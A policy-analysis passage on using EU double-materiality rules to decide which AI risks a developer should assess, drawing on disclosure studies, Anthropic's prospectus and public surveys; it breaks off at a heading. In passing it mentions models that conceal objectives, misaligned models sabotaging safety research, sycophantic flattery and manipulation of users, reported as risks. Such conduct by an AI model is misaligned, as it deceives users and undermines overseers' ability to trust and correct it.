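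Writing down both scores also shows how much harm the developer is relying on its safeguards to prevent. In the original estimate, the difference between the scores is 990 expected deaths a year. Where the difference is large, the safeguards deserve the most thorough testing. Outsiders would still need some way to verify the results.

Existing arrangements already come close to this separation:

- **OpenAI.** None of the five criteria in its *Preparedness Framework* gives credit for OpenAI's own safeguards. The High and Critical thresholds are gross measures too, and safeguards come in only afterwards.
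- **Google.** Its critical capability levels are also gross measures.
- **Anthropic.** Its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are gross. The one for sabotage is partly net, because it depends on a system's access and autonomy, and Anthropic has some control over both.
- **The EU Code of Practice.** Signatories must assess the four fixed risks whatever their safeguards. For other risks, they consider how people will get access to the model, so a restricted release could keep a risk off the list.

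The separation is therefore clearest for a few well-known dangers. For other risks, a developer that wanted to use gross scoring would first have to define it, which is harder than it looks. The scarcity of fissile material, for example, is a barrier that exists independently of OpenAI's safeguards, so it makes sense to count it even in a gross score. The developer should leave out only the protections that it controls and could weaken or lose.

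Some protections are part of the model itself. A developer can test for dangerous knowledge with a version of the model that it hasn't trained to refuse. But if the risk is that a model deceives its users, there is no obvious unprotected version to score, because a model without the training that makes it honest would be a different model. The developer could treat such training as part of the model and leave out only external controls, such as monitoring and limits on access, but it would still have to test whether the training had worked.

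The longer list is a drawback of gross scoring, but the developer can reduce the extra work by reusing earlier results. If a previous assessment showed that a safeguard worked, and neither the model nor the safeguard has changed much since, a short check may be enough. A new model with much greater capabilities would need a full assessment, even if the safeguard was the same.

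## What the financial test catches and what it misses

All the scores so far measure harm to people outside the company. The financial test instead combines the likelihood of an event with the size of its effect on the developer's own finances, over the short, medium and long term.

EFRAG's general standard covers more than ordinary accounts do. A developer would include losses that are not yet in its books, such as those from lawsuits nobody has filed yet, and losses that reach it through suppliers or customers. The company normally starts with its impacts and considers which of them could cost it money. It then looks for risks unrelated to those impacts, such as a flood at a data centre.

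The financial test is less sensitive to rare disasters than the impact test, for two reasons. The rule that severity takes precedence over likelihood applies to human rights harms, and there is no similar rule for financial losses. The standard also tells companies to consider financial effects using "likely scenarios/forecasts". A developer that took this phrase literally would ignore any event with a one-in-1,000 chance of happening.

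### How harm to others becomes a cost

Companies pay for harming people when victims sue, regulators impose fines or customers leave. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright claim, and its insurance did not cover the full amount (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Such costs can change what a company does. Allmendinger and colleagues give the example of Meta, which stopped using face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million settlement of a privacy case against it.

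The financial test catches a harm through liability only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to the company and has a legal claim. An author whose book a developer copied may meet all three conditions, but a voter whose local newspaper closed because AI summaries took its readers probably meets none. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with harm from general-purpose AI. Harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice, and developers, application builders, deployers and users all share responsibility.

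Defenders of a purely financial rule expect serious harms to eventually cost the company that causes them money. If they are right, those harms should appear in what companies tell their investors.

### What companies tell their investors

Allmendinger and colleagues compared AI incidents with companies' disclosures of AI risk. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies registered with the SEC. Two language models used written codebooks to label the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings by the 24 MIT risk types. For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next filing.

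Only 1,901 incidents were usable. Of the rest, 6,771 involved no SEC-registered company, and 329 lacked a suitable filing before or after the event. The usable incidents divided as follows:

| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only beforehand | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

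Coverage varied widely by type of harm. Filings covered 67% of system failures, in which an AI system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack, but 2% of "social system harms", which damage public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. There were 65 incidents of harm to the information ecosystem, including the loss of traffic to Turkish news outlets, and the companies disclosed that type of risk for none of them.

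Even when companies disclosed a harm, they often described it only as a problem for themselves. Of 383 disclosed incidents in the category of AI safety, failures and limitations, 245 matched passages that named only the company as the victim.

The share of incidents that companies missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026 because the number of disclosed incidents rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70. The number of missed incidents stayed at roughly 25 to 35 a quarter.

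Companies also seem to have learned little from their own accidents. The share of companies that disclosed any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Companies began to disclose a new type of risk 972 times, but only 6% of these disclosures came within a year after an incident of that type involving the company. Some of the warnings were also too vague to help a developer choose its tests. When Microsoft's Bing Chat invented facts in long conversations, the study counted the risk as disclosed because a Microsoft filing contained the sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed."

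Social system harms hardly shared in the improvement at all. Companies missed 99% of them before 2024 and 96% afterwards.

### How far to trust the figures

To test whether the gap between kinds of harm could be a coincidence, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year 1,000 times. By chance, companies would have disclosed 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms in advance, but they actually disclosed 62% and 1%. The gap also persisted within the 13 companies involved in both kinds of incident, at 52 percentage points compared with 61 across all incidents. Changing how incidents were dated had little effect on the results, and a human coder agreed closely with the main model on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

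The 2% figure is less robust. When the researchers used seven broad risk categories instead of 24 types, the share of social system harms that companies missed fell from 98% to 58%. When they counted a mention of any AI harm at all, it fell to 33%. They reasonably object that the broad categories combine unlike risks, so a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would count as disclosing damage to the whole information ecosystem. Companies still missed social system harms more often than system failures at every level of detail, but the size of the gap depends a lot on how finely the risks are sorted.

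The sample is also a poor match for the frontier developers. OpenAI was absent because it was private, although it was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Anthropic was absent too. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the usable incidents. Misuse by malicious actors makes up 43% of all incidents but only 8% of the usable ones, largely because the records often name no company. The databases rely on media coverage, and they can't show how the rule would handle a kind of disaster that has never happened.

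The study looked only at disclosures, so an undisclosed incident may have cost the company nothing, or it may have cost money that the company didn't report. The first explanation seems more likely for social system harms, since companies disclosed privacy and discrimination incidents, where victims can complain or sue, much more often. The financial test in American securities law also differs slightly from the one in the ESRS. The study is still the best available evidence of what a financial test catches in practice, and it suggests that the test largely misses harms spread across a whole society.

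### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing evidence. On 26 October 2026 it filed a prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it first sells shares to the public. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and its market value briefly exceeded $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*) but has since delayed its listing, probably until 2027 (Barmann, 2026, *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*).

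In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also describes models that conceal their objectives, attacks on infrastructure, and AI that concentrates wealth and power within and between countries. The companies in the incident study almost never disclosed concentration of power as a harm, but a company can include such harms in a document written for investors if it is willing to discuss them.

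Critics still found the filing lacking. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that it describes these harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. He compared the filing with his own register of AI risks and found that it mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. One entry in his register concerns a Polish doctor whose skills declined through relying on an algorithm, a kind of harm that is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit against Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that the filing mentions existential risk too briefly and plays down the danger.

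A company that sells shares can get into trouble for leaving out a risk, so it has good reason to list every risk it can. Anthropic's filing spends 69,800 words, about 30% of its length, on risks ranging from human extinction to the reputation of its chief executive. This is close to the avalanche of trivial information that the Supreme Court worried about in 1976, although not all of it is trivial. A developer could use such a document to find candidate risks, but it would still need a way to choose which ones to assess.

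### The most that owners can lose

The financial test does have a way to choose, since it gives each risk a score for likelihood and size. For catastrophes the score goes badly wrong, because shareholders can normally lose no more than the value of their shares. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and would have to pay for all the harm it caused until its money ran out. If *p* is the yearly chance of an event, *H* the harm to others and *V* the value of the company, then

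*expected loss to owners = p × min(H, V)*

Here are three invented risks for this developer:

| | Large privacy breach | Ruinous accident | Global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in a given year | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Harm to others | $10 billion | $500 billion | $10 trillion |
| Owners' loss if it happens | $10 billion | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| Expected harm per year | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $10 billion |
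| Expected loss to owners per year | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

The accident and the catastrophe get the same financial score, even though the catastrophe does twenty times as much harm. The privacy breach gets twice the catastrophe's score, even though its expected harm is a tenth as large.

This can keep a catastrophe off the list of material risks as well as distort its ranking, because the company multiplies each loss by its likelihood. The owners can't lose more than *V*, so their expected loss can't exceed *p × V*. If the developer sets its cut-off at 0.2% of its value, or $1 billion a year, no event with a yearly chance below 0.2% can reach it, however much harm the event would do. The privacy breach therefore goes on the list, but the catastrophe doesn't. A developer could avoid this by treating its own ruin as a special case, much as the impact test treats severe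 harms to human rights, but the 2026 text doesn't require it to.

Law and economics scholars call a company in this position "judgment-proof" because it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that such a company takes too little care. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) summarises the economist Steven Shavell's classic argument that a party unable to pay for all the damage will disregard any liability above what it owns.

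Suppose the developer could completely remove the risk of the global catastrophe with safeguards that cost $2 billion a year. By the table's figures, the safeguards would prevent $10 billion of expected harm a year, so they are well worth having. But they would save the owners only $0.5 billion, so a developer that considered only its owners' money would not pay for them and would have little reason to investigate the risk.

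Anthropic is rich enough that only very large harms would exceed what it could pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* asks whether frontier AI companies could pay damages of about $20 billion, most or all of which insurers could feasibly cover. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, so it could pay that sum from its own money. A harm of $10 trillion would be about five times Anthropic's highest reported value, and victims could not collect even that value, because the share price would collapse as soon as investors understood what had happened.

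Insurance wouldn't close the gap. Anthropic warns in its filing that losses from a catastrophic incident might exceed what any single insurer, or even the whole industry, could cover. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) adds that the company's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

Limited liability has exceptions. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that existing legal doctrines can make a company's owners liable for harm it causes, directly or indirectly. This could matter a great deal if a rich parent company put a dangerous project in a small subsidiary. But no owner has $10 trillion, and human extinction would leave nobody to sue, so the exceptions raise the limit on owners' losses but don't remove it.

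The test also misses smaller harms. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents in the study, and Apple before only 12 of 72. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in companies of that size. A $1 billion lawsuit is 0.2% of the value of a $500 billion company but only 0.05% of the value of a $2 trillion one. As a developer grows, its owners have more to lose in a catastrophe, but it can also harm more people before the harm matters to investors.

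### Investors who own shares in everything else

This argument treats the owners as if they had no other investments. Many large investors, such as pension funds, own small parts of thousands of companies. Suppose a fund owns 1% of the $500 billion developer and 1% of the rest of the stock market, which for simplicity is worth $100 trillion. If a catastrophe destroys the developer and a tenth of the value of everything else, the fund loses $5 billion on the developer and $100 billion on its other shares. The fund therefore has a strong financial reason to want the developer to study the risk, even if there is no such reason in the developer's own accounts.

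This is a serious objection to the idea that investors don't care about catastrophes, but it doesn't fix the gap in the ESRS test. Paragraph 45 of the 2026 text defines financial materiality by what investors and lenders need to know when they decide whether to provide money, which could include the effect on their other holdings. But under paragraph 47, only effects on the company's own finances count, so the $100 billion loss would not raise the developer's score. A developer could adapt the test to include that loss, but would then have to estimate damage to the whole economy, which is most of the work of an impact assessment.

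Such investors may also lack the votes to insist. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company run by the founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. Pension funds could refuse to buy Anthropic's stock, but they could not outvote the founders on those matters. A separate trust can generally elect a majority of the board.

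Even for an investor who owned the entire stock market, the financial test would catch only harms that reduce share prices. A manipulated election might not lower them, and neither would the deaths of people too poor to buy what companies sell.

Anthropic's legal form offers another way around the problem. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people "materially affected" by its conduct. Its directors can therefore consider a harm that costs shareholders nothing. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harms that others bear. In effect, he wants it to add the impact test of double materiality.

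### When regulators send the bill

Governments can also make the financial test catch more harms by making companies pay for harms that would otherwise cost them nothing. Allmendinger and colleagues favour this approach and list some existing powers. The European Commission can fine a very large online platform up to 6% of its global turnover. For practices that the EU AI Act prohibits, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of global turnover, whichever is higher. A harm that could bring such a fine is much more likely to be financially material.

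A fine based on turnover has its own upper limit, though. If the limit is 7%, a developer with a turnover of $50 billion would be fined at most $3.5 billion, whether the public loses $5 billion or $5 trillion. The fine gives the developer a reason to prevent either loss, but no additional reason to prevent the larger one.

An investigation can make poor safety work financially material before a catastrophe happens or a court finds that the work hurt anyone. In 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed the demand in its prospectus and said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, as Axios reported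 in October.

In the second case, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in November to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). If the nonprofits won, the companies would lose a great deal of money even if no disaster had happened. A developer that gave the suit even a small chance of success might well have to count it as material.

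But in that case the test catches the risk of a lawsuit, which a developer can reduce without reducing the danger. The nonprofits rely partly on company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Chakravorti reports that Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". The easiest response would be to stop making such statements. By the same reasoning, an honest written list of dangers could itself look like a financial risk, so using the financial test to draw up such lists could discourage developers from making them honest.

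### Does the financial test add any risks worth assessing?

The test adds three kinds of risk to those that pass the impact test, and few of them need a safety assessment.

The financial test catches some harms that are fairly mild for each victim but expensive for the company, such as copyright infringement. Infringement might score well below a chatbot that encourages suicide on the impact test, but a $1.5 billion settlement is plainly material to most companies. The developer should certainly look into it, but that is a job more for lawyers than for the specialists who test models.

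Other financial risks come from outside the developer, such as new regulation or a dispute with a government. Nolan describes how Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models led to its designation as a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic could lose customers as a result, but testing a model would not help prevent that.

The most useful additions come from resources the company depends on. A chip shortage mainly threatens the business, but Anthropic also depends on its own models, which write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including its safety research. According to Nolan, the prospectus warns that misaligned models could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into future models. An analyst who thought only about customers could easily overlook this, and would be more likely to find it by going through everything the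 company relies on. Another example is a shortage of money that forces a developer to cut its testing. Both this risk and the risk from misaligned models could end in serious harm to the public, so they would also pass the impact test if somebody proposed them, and the financial analysis helps by bringing them to somebody's attention.

The financial test may also help inside the company. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that once a company includes a risk in its filings, it may also monitor and oversee that risk through its internal risk management. A safety team that wants money for a test will probably persuade a finance director more easily with an estimate of the company's losses than with an estimate of other people's.

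A developer could therefore use the financial test to find candidate risks, then apply the impact test to each one and move purely commercial risks to a separate list for other staff. This departs from double materiality, under which a chip shortage would belong on the assessment list for its financial effect alone. But a developer with enough specialists for only ten full assessments should not use one of those assessments on a chip shortage.

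## Who is consulted and what their input can settle

To apply the impact test, a developer has to judge how badly a harm would hurt people, and it can learn some of that only by asking them. Under the 2026 text, what a company hears from affected stakeholders during its ongoing due diligence is "a key input" to the test. Affected stakeholders are people or groups whose interests the company or its business partners affect or could affect. EFRAG lists workers, affected communities, and consumers and end-users as typical categories, and tells companies to pay particular attention to especially vulnerable people in each category. For a chatbot, the especially vulnerable users might be children or people in a mental health crisis.

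A company doesn't have to run a separate consultation for its materiality assessment. It can reuse what it learned in due diligence, though the ESRS don't require it to carry out due diligence. It may also ask affected people for direct input, including comments on its conclusions, and unions and NGOs can represent them.

The firmest consultation rule is in EU accounting law, which requires management to inform workers' representatives and discuss with them how the company obtains and verifies its sustainability information. This could be useful at an AI developer, where staff are often the first to notice a problem. OpenAI's employees were discussing sycophancy well before the GPT-4o update, but the company had no obligation to test for it.

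### Whom companies ask

Companies usually consult through surveys, interviews and workshops. EFRAG's *State of Play 2025* (2025) covers 656 sustainability reports for the 2024 financial year and counts whom the companies involved in their materiality assessments:

| Group | Share of companies that consulted it |
|---|---|
| Employees and other insiders | 97% |
| Clients | about 70% |
| Suppliers | about 65% |
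| Investors | about 60% |
| Public authorities | 36% |
| NGOs | 33% |
| Communities | 30% |
| Academics | 14% |
| Trade unions | 11% |

EFRAG used generative AI to read the reports and checked 50 of them by hand for each question, so the figures are approximate, but it is clear enough that companies mostly consult people they already do business with. EFRAG's follow-up study of 905 reports (EFRAG, 2026) has no section on consultation, so these may be the best figures available for some time.

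Some manufacturers and other non-financial companies asked people living near their sites about noise, pollution and changes in land use. Financial companies tended to use proxies. EFRAG's examples of how they engaged with local communities include talking to clients, investors and financial analysts. An investor may know a bank well, but is a poor source on what it's like to live beside a mine the bank financed. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it asked a hospital's purchasing department how its model affects patients.

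A company that never consults its neighbours is also less likely to learn that it is harming them, and may then conclude that it has no reason to consult them. In the same 656 reports, 30% of companies found the topic of affected communities material, the same share that consulted communities. EFRAG doesn't say whether they were the same companies, and a company with no factories may have been right to do neither.

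EFRAG counted which groups companies consulted, but not whether their input changed anything. The 2023 text requires companies to report on their engagement, according to a guide to the rules by SER, the Dutch Social and Economic Council. EY (2026) reviewed 196 second-year reports and found that such disclosures are common but vary in depth and clarity. Readers can often learn that a company held a workshop, but much less often which topic it added as a result.

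### When popularity replaces severity

Before the ESRS, many companies presented their results as a materiality matrix, a chart that placed each topic along two axes. GRI's older guidelines used one axis for the significance of the company's impacts and the other for the topic's influence on stakeholders' assessments and decisions. According to Sustainable Brands' *G4 Revamps Materiality While Staying True to Its Roots*, most companies replaced the first axis with the potential impact on their own business. Their charts then plotted what would affect the company against what people said they cared about, with no axis for how much harm the company did.

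*The reality of materiality*, by the business association WBCSD, supports this account. WBCSD examined 428 materiality assessments its members published between 2017 and 2019, and interviewed 20 companies. About 55% of the assessments used a label such as "stakeholder importance", while only 7.5% specifically mentioned the company's impact on society. To measure stakeholder importance, companies asked a selection of people which topics they thought most important. The interviewees admitted that this question was too vague. Someone who ticks "data privacy" might mean that a leak would hurt the public, or that it would hurt the company.

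These assessments predate the ESRS and GRI's current definition of material topics. But even under the newer rules, a company can use a survey to set the severity score, and the resulting calculation can be badly wrong.

Companies typically average the scores from different groups, according to the software vendor Ansarada's *Double materiality & stakeholder weighting*. Suppose a developer asks four groups to rate two candidate risks from 1 to 5 (the ratings are invented):

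| | Customers | Employees | Investors | People whose photos are online | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent outages | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Fake sexual images | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |

With a cut-off of 3, outages go on the assessment list and fake sexual images don't. Three of the four groups have little to fear from the images, and their low scores outweigh the high score from the group that does. Weighting the groups equally wouldn't change this, because the example already does so.

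The developer could take the highest score instead of the average, as it would for the three characteristics of severity. But then everything would be material to someone, a problem WBCSD also describes. The customers' 5 for outages would count as much as the victims' 5 for fake images. I don't think any formula for combining votes can fix this, because the groups are answering different questions. It would be better to ask the fourth group what such images do to people, then score the severity from that evidence.

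Satisfied customers can also misjudge harm, as trial users did when they liked OpenAI's sycophantic update. Users will rate a flattering model highly even while it hurts some of them.

### Whom a developer would have to hear from

Affected stakeholders can be harder to reach for an AI developer than for a mining company, which can find the people who live near its mines. If a model helped someone cause a pandemic, the affected stakeholders would be everyone alive, most of whom have never used the model and live in countries where the developer has no office.

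A random sample can represent a whole country fairly well, but it is a poor way to find a small group that a product has badly hurt. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one adult in 10,000. In the United States that is more than 25,000 people. The chance that a random survey of 500 adults includes even one of them is

*1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 5%*

A survey of 52,000 respondents would include about five of these people, too few to noticeably change the percentages. The developer would do much better to look for them through crisis lines, doctors, schools, user complaints and victims' groups.

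Proxies also have their own interests and gaps in knowledge. A union may care more about its members' jobs than about people who have no job, and a digital rights group may know nothing about biology. The developer has an incentive to invite friendly organisations. It could easily leave out Public Citizen, which surely has views on which risks matter but is suing five AI companies. An outside body could choose the proxies instead, under published rules, and the developer could be required to hear at least one organisation that opposes its work.

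People who aren't born yet can't be consulted, and the 2026 text doesn't mention them. It says companies may treat nature as a "silent" affected stakeholder. SER notes that under the 2023 text, a company can use data on ecology and species conservation instead of consultation. A developer could take a similar approach to future people by gathering evidence on how long each harm would last and whether later generations could undo it. It could also appoint someone to argue their case whenever it compares risks.

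Future people cannot dismiss an advocate who misrepresents them. One advocate might think they would want AI development to slow down, and another that they would want the medical benefits sooner. It seems safe to assume that they would prefer to inherit a world with working institutions and no engineered pandemics, so the advocate should mostly focus on harms that threaten those preferences. Extinction is harder to judge because philosophers disagree about whether people who never come to exist have lost anything, and consultation will not settle that. But extinction would still be at the top of the severity scale because everyone alive would die.

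### What Anthropic has asked the public

Anthropic has run two very large exercises of this kind. For the first wave of its Public Record survey (Anthropic, 2026), the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents picked the harms that concerned them from a list of 20 possible harms from AI and rated how worried they were.

Job loss was the most common fear in the survey (64%), followed by becoming unable to think for oneself (56%) and misinformation (52%). People worried more about misuse, such as crime, surveillance and terrorism, than about AI "going rogue". Anthropic points out that the most common fears all have precedents in earlier technology. This would make sense if people judge AI partly by how earlier technology affected them, and it makes a survey like this a weak guide to harms without a precedent.

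The percentages also measure how many people worry, not how bad the harm would be. Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", so someone mildly uneasy about job loss counted as much as someone very worried about it. Anthropic chose the 20 harms itself, so respondents could rank them but not report any it had missed.

The other exercise, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, was better suited to finding missed harms. An AI interviewer held open-ended conversations with Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages during a week in December. One American technical support specialist described being laid off by a company that wanted to replace them with an AI system. Educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as average to say they had seen firsthand a decline in people's thinking skills. But everyone in the study used Claude, so it could not reach people who are affected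 by AI but have never used a chatbot.

When Anthropic announced the Public Record results, it mentioned policy proposals "relevant to these findings", including mandatory independent testing and support for workers, but it didn't name any risk that it had added to an assessment list or dropped from one in response. Job loss, the most common fear in every state, is not a threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* or a category in OpenAI's or Google's frameworks. There may be good reasons for that, since tests of a single model reveal little about a labour market and Anthropic studies the economic effects separately. A developer that consults the public about risks should still explain such omissions in writing.

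In other polls, respondents expect harms that fit none of the developers' categories. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 69% of US adults expect AI to weaken bonds between people at least somewhat, and that 64% think it will undermine our sense of purpose by replacing us in most tasks. A developer could hardly test for lost purpose before release, but it could at least list it as a candidate risk and ask whether some part of it, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, is testable.

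Opinion can also divide along party lines. Anthropic found fear of job loss nearly equal among Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%) in late 2025. In September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The questions differ, so the two polls don't show that the partisan gap has grown. Respondents' party preferences don't affect the danger of an engineered pandemic, so they shouldn't affect a developer's estimate of it.

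### What affected people know and what specialists know

The rough rule for choosing what to assess was to multiply the chance of a harm by its size and by the share of it that an assessment could prevent. Different people are well placed to judge each factor.

Affected people know things about severity that specialists cannot learn from desk research. Someone depicted in a fake sexual image can explain whether removing it repaired the damage, which bears directly on the harm's irremediable character. Affected people also know about harms that have already happened, which the impact test assesses without regard to likelihood.

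Users' testimony has limits. In the Public Record survey, only about a fifth of those who worried about depending on AI said that losing it tomorrow would disrupt them significantly, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. The people most dependent on AI may be the least worried about depending on it. Rainie and Anderson found that 22% of chatbot users had felt manipulated. The true figure could be higher, because manipulation works best on people who don't notice it, or lower, if some users mistook ordinary persuasion for manipulation. A developer should treat such answers as evidence to investigate.

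Experience of past harms tells people little about the probability of a harm that has never occurred. Estimating the likelihood of a biological attack requires knowing which steps in making a pathogen are hard and how much a model helps with them. Estimating the likelihood of loss of control requires knowing how models behave when they appear to be unobserved. A poll about either risk would mostly measure what respondents have read in the news.

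Even so, a developer's own staff shouldn't make these estimates alone. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared the expectations of US adults with those of Anthropic's staff. The sample was 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, surveyed in August, according to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now but very different views of what comes next:

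| | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% of adults | 91% |
| Think AI could handle 80% or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | over half |

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the groups seem to disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, rather than about the consequences of that capability.

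The choice of panel matters when scoring catastrophic risks, because several of them depend on models becoming much more capable. A panel of Anthropic staff would probably find these risks more plausible than a panel drawn from the public would. The staff see unreleased models and may well be right. But they also chose to work at a company whose founders expected rapid progress, and many of them stand to gain from it, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it looks.

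A developer can't use the survey to decide which risks to assess, because its findings concern capabilities, work and economic growth. They don't cover how bad people think particular harms would be or how likely a biological attack or loss of control is. The 39% is the share of adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery, not the probability of one. Nobody will know before 2030 which group was right.

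Estimating the **share of harm an assessment could prevent** is mostly a job for specialists, and at least one study has asked them a similar question. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 specialists in five fields how well 27 safety measures would work against four kinds of risk, from weapons to discrimination. Between 70% and 86%, depending on the risk, agreed that risk assessments before deployment would be effective. They had to make the generous assumption that the law required each measure and that competent regulators oversaw it. The percentages also measure how many specialists agreed, not how much harm an assessment would prevent, so a developer couldn't put them into the formula. Only 7.9% of the panel came from industry, so its bias is the reverse of what a developer would get by asking its own staff.

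Neither victims nor specialists can decide for everyone else how to compare unlike harms, such as a manipulated election and a chemical attack. Specialist knowledge doesn't give a person's opinion on this more weight. A developer could reasonably convene a panel of ordinary people, give them time and evidence, and ask them to compare specific cases. The panel could still undervalue harm to an unpopular minority, so it shouldn't be able to remove a severe harm to human rights from the list of risks to assess.

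### Hazards that a developer can't describe openly

Some consultations would be dangerous if the developer disclosed everything it knew. For example, it can't tell a public panel which step in making a pathogen its model has just made easier, because would-be attackers would learn this too.

Dividing the questions removes much of this difficulty. A panel can judge how bad a million deaths would be, compared with other harms, without learning how anybody might cause them. Only the people who estimate the likelihood need the dangerous details, and they can work under confidentiality rules. Because the public can't check these estimates at all, some of the estimators should come from outside the company, perhaps from the evaluators that developers have begun to give access to.

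A developer might also use secrecy as an excuse, saying a risk is too sensitive to discuss when it is really embarrassing or when discussing it would reveal an unreleased product. A simple rule would let the developer withhold how a harm could come about, but require it to publish that it considered the risk, how severe it judged the harm to be, and whether it listed the risk. In rare cases, even naming the risk could give somebody the idea. The developer could then keep the entry sealed only if an outside reviewer agreed and set a date to look at it again.

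### A division of roles

A developer could write the following into its procedure:

| Task | Who does it | Limit on their role |
|---|---|---|
| Propose candidate risks | Anyone, including staff, users, unions, NGOs and critics | A proposal earns a short review, not a full assessment |
| Describe how bad a harm is | People who have suffered it or something similar, or their proxies; an advocate for future people | They supply evidence of severity and don't vote on the score |
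| Estimate likelihood and the number of people at risk | Specialists, some from outside the company | They give ranges and reasons, and opinion polls don't count |
| Compare unlike harms and advise on the cut-off | A public panel that an outside body recruits | It gives its advice before anybody has scored the risks |
| Decide the assessment list | A named executive | They explain in writing any departure from the advice |
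| Reply to those consulted | The developer | It publishes what their input changed, apart from hazardous details |

Using an outside body to recruit the panel would cost little and might make people more willing to believe the result. In the Public Record survey, 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts.

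The procedure also needs a rule that public input can add a risk or raise its severity rating, but that a lack of public concern can never remove one. Job loss would then get at least a short review because so many people fear it, and the developer would have to publish its reasons if it decided not to assess the risk further. A biological attack would go on the list because of its severity and the specialists' estimates, even if nobody on the panel had thought of it.

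## What happened when companies applied the method

Large EU companies have published two rounds of reports under the 2023 text, for the financial years 2024 and 2025. Hardly any of them develop advanced AI models, but their task was similar to the one an AI developer would face. They had to sort a long list of possible harms, could mostly choose their own cut-offs, and had a stake in the result.

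For *Double Materiality in Practice*, Nahrstedt drew a random sample of 350 listed companies, balanced by sector and market value, and kept the 241 that described their first report as fully compliant. Nahrstedt read each report by hand and recorded, for each of the ten ESRS topics, whether the company had found a material harm, benefit, financial risk or financial opportunity. Nahrstedt counted a topic as material if the company had found at least one of these.

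All but one of the companies in the sample (99.6%) found climate change and their own workforce material. Business conduct was material for 97.1%, and affected communities for only 37.9%. Results for affected communities varied widely by sector, with nine of the 11 utilities finding them material compared with only five of the 23 information technology companies.

The method shortens a list to some extent, even if nearly every company finds the same topics material. EFRAG's *State of Play 2026* (2026) reports that companies found an average of 6.4 out of ten topics material. At that rate, a developer that started from MIT's 24 risk types would have to assess about 15 in full, which would still be too many if it had specialists for only ten.

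These figures show what companies concluded, but neither Nahrstedt nor EFRAG checked whether those conclusions were right. Leaving a topic out can be correct, for example when a software company affects no community.

### The second year

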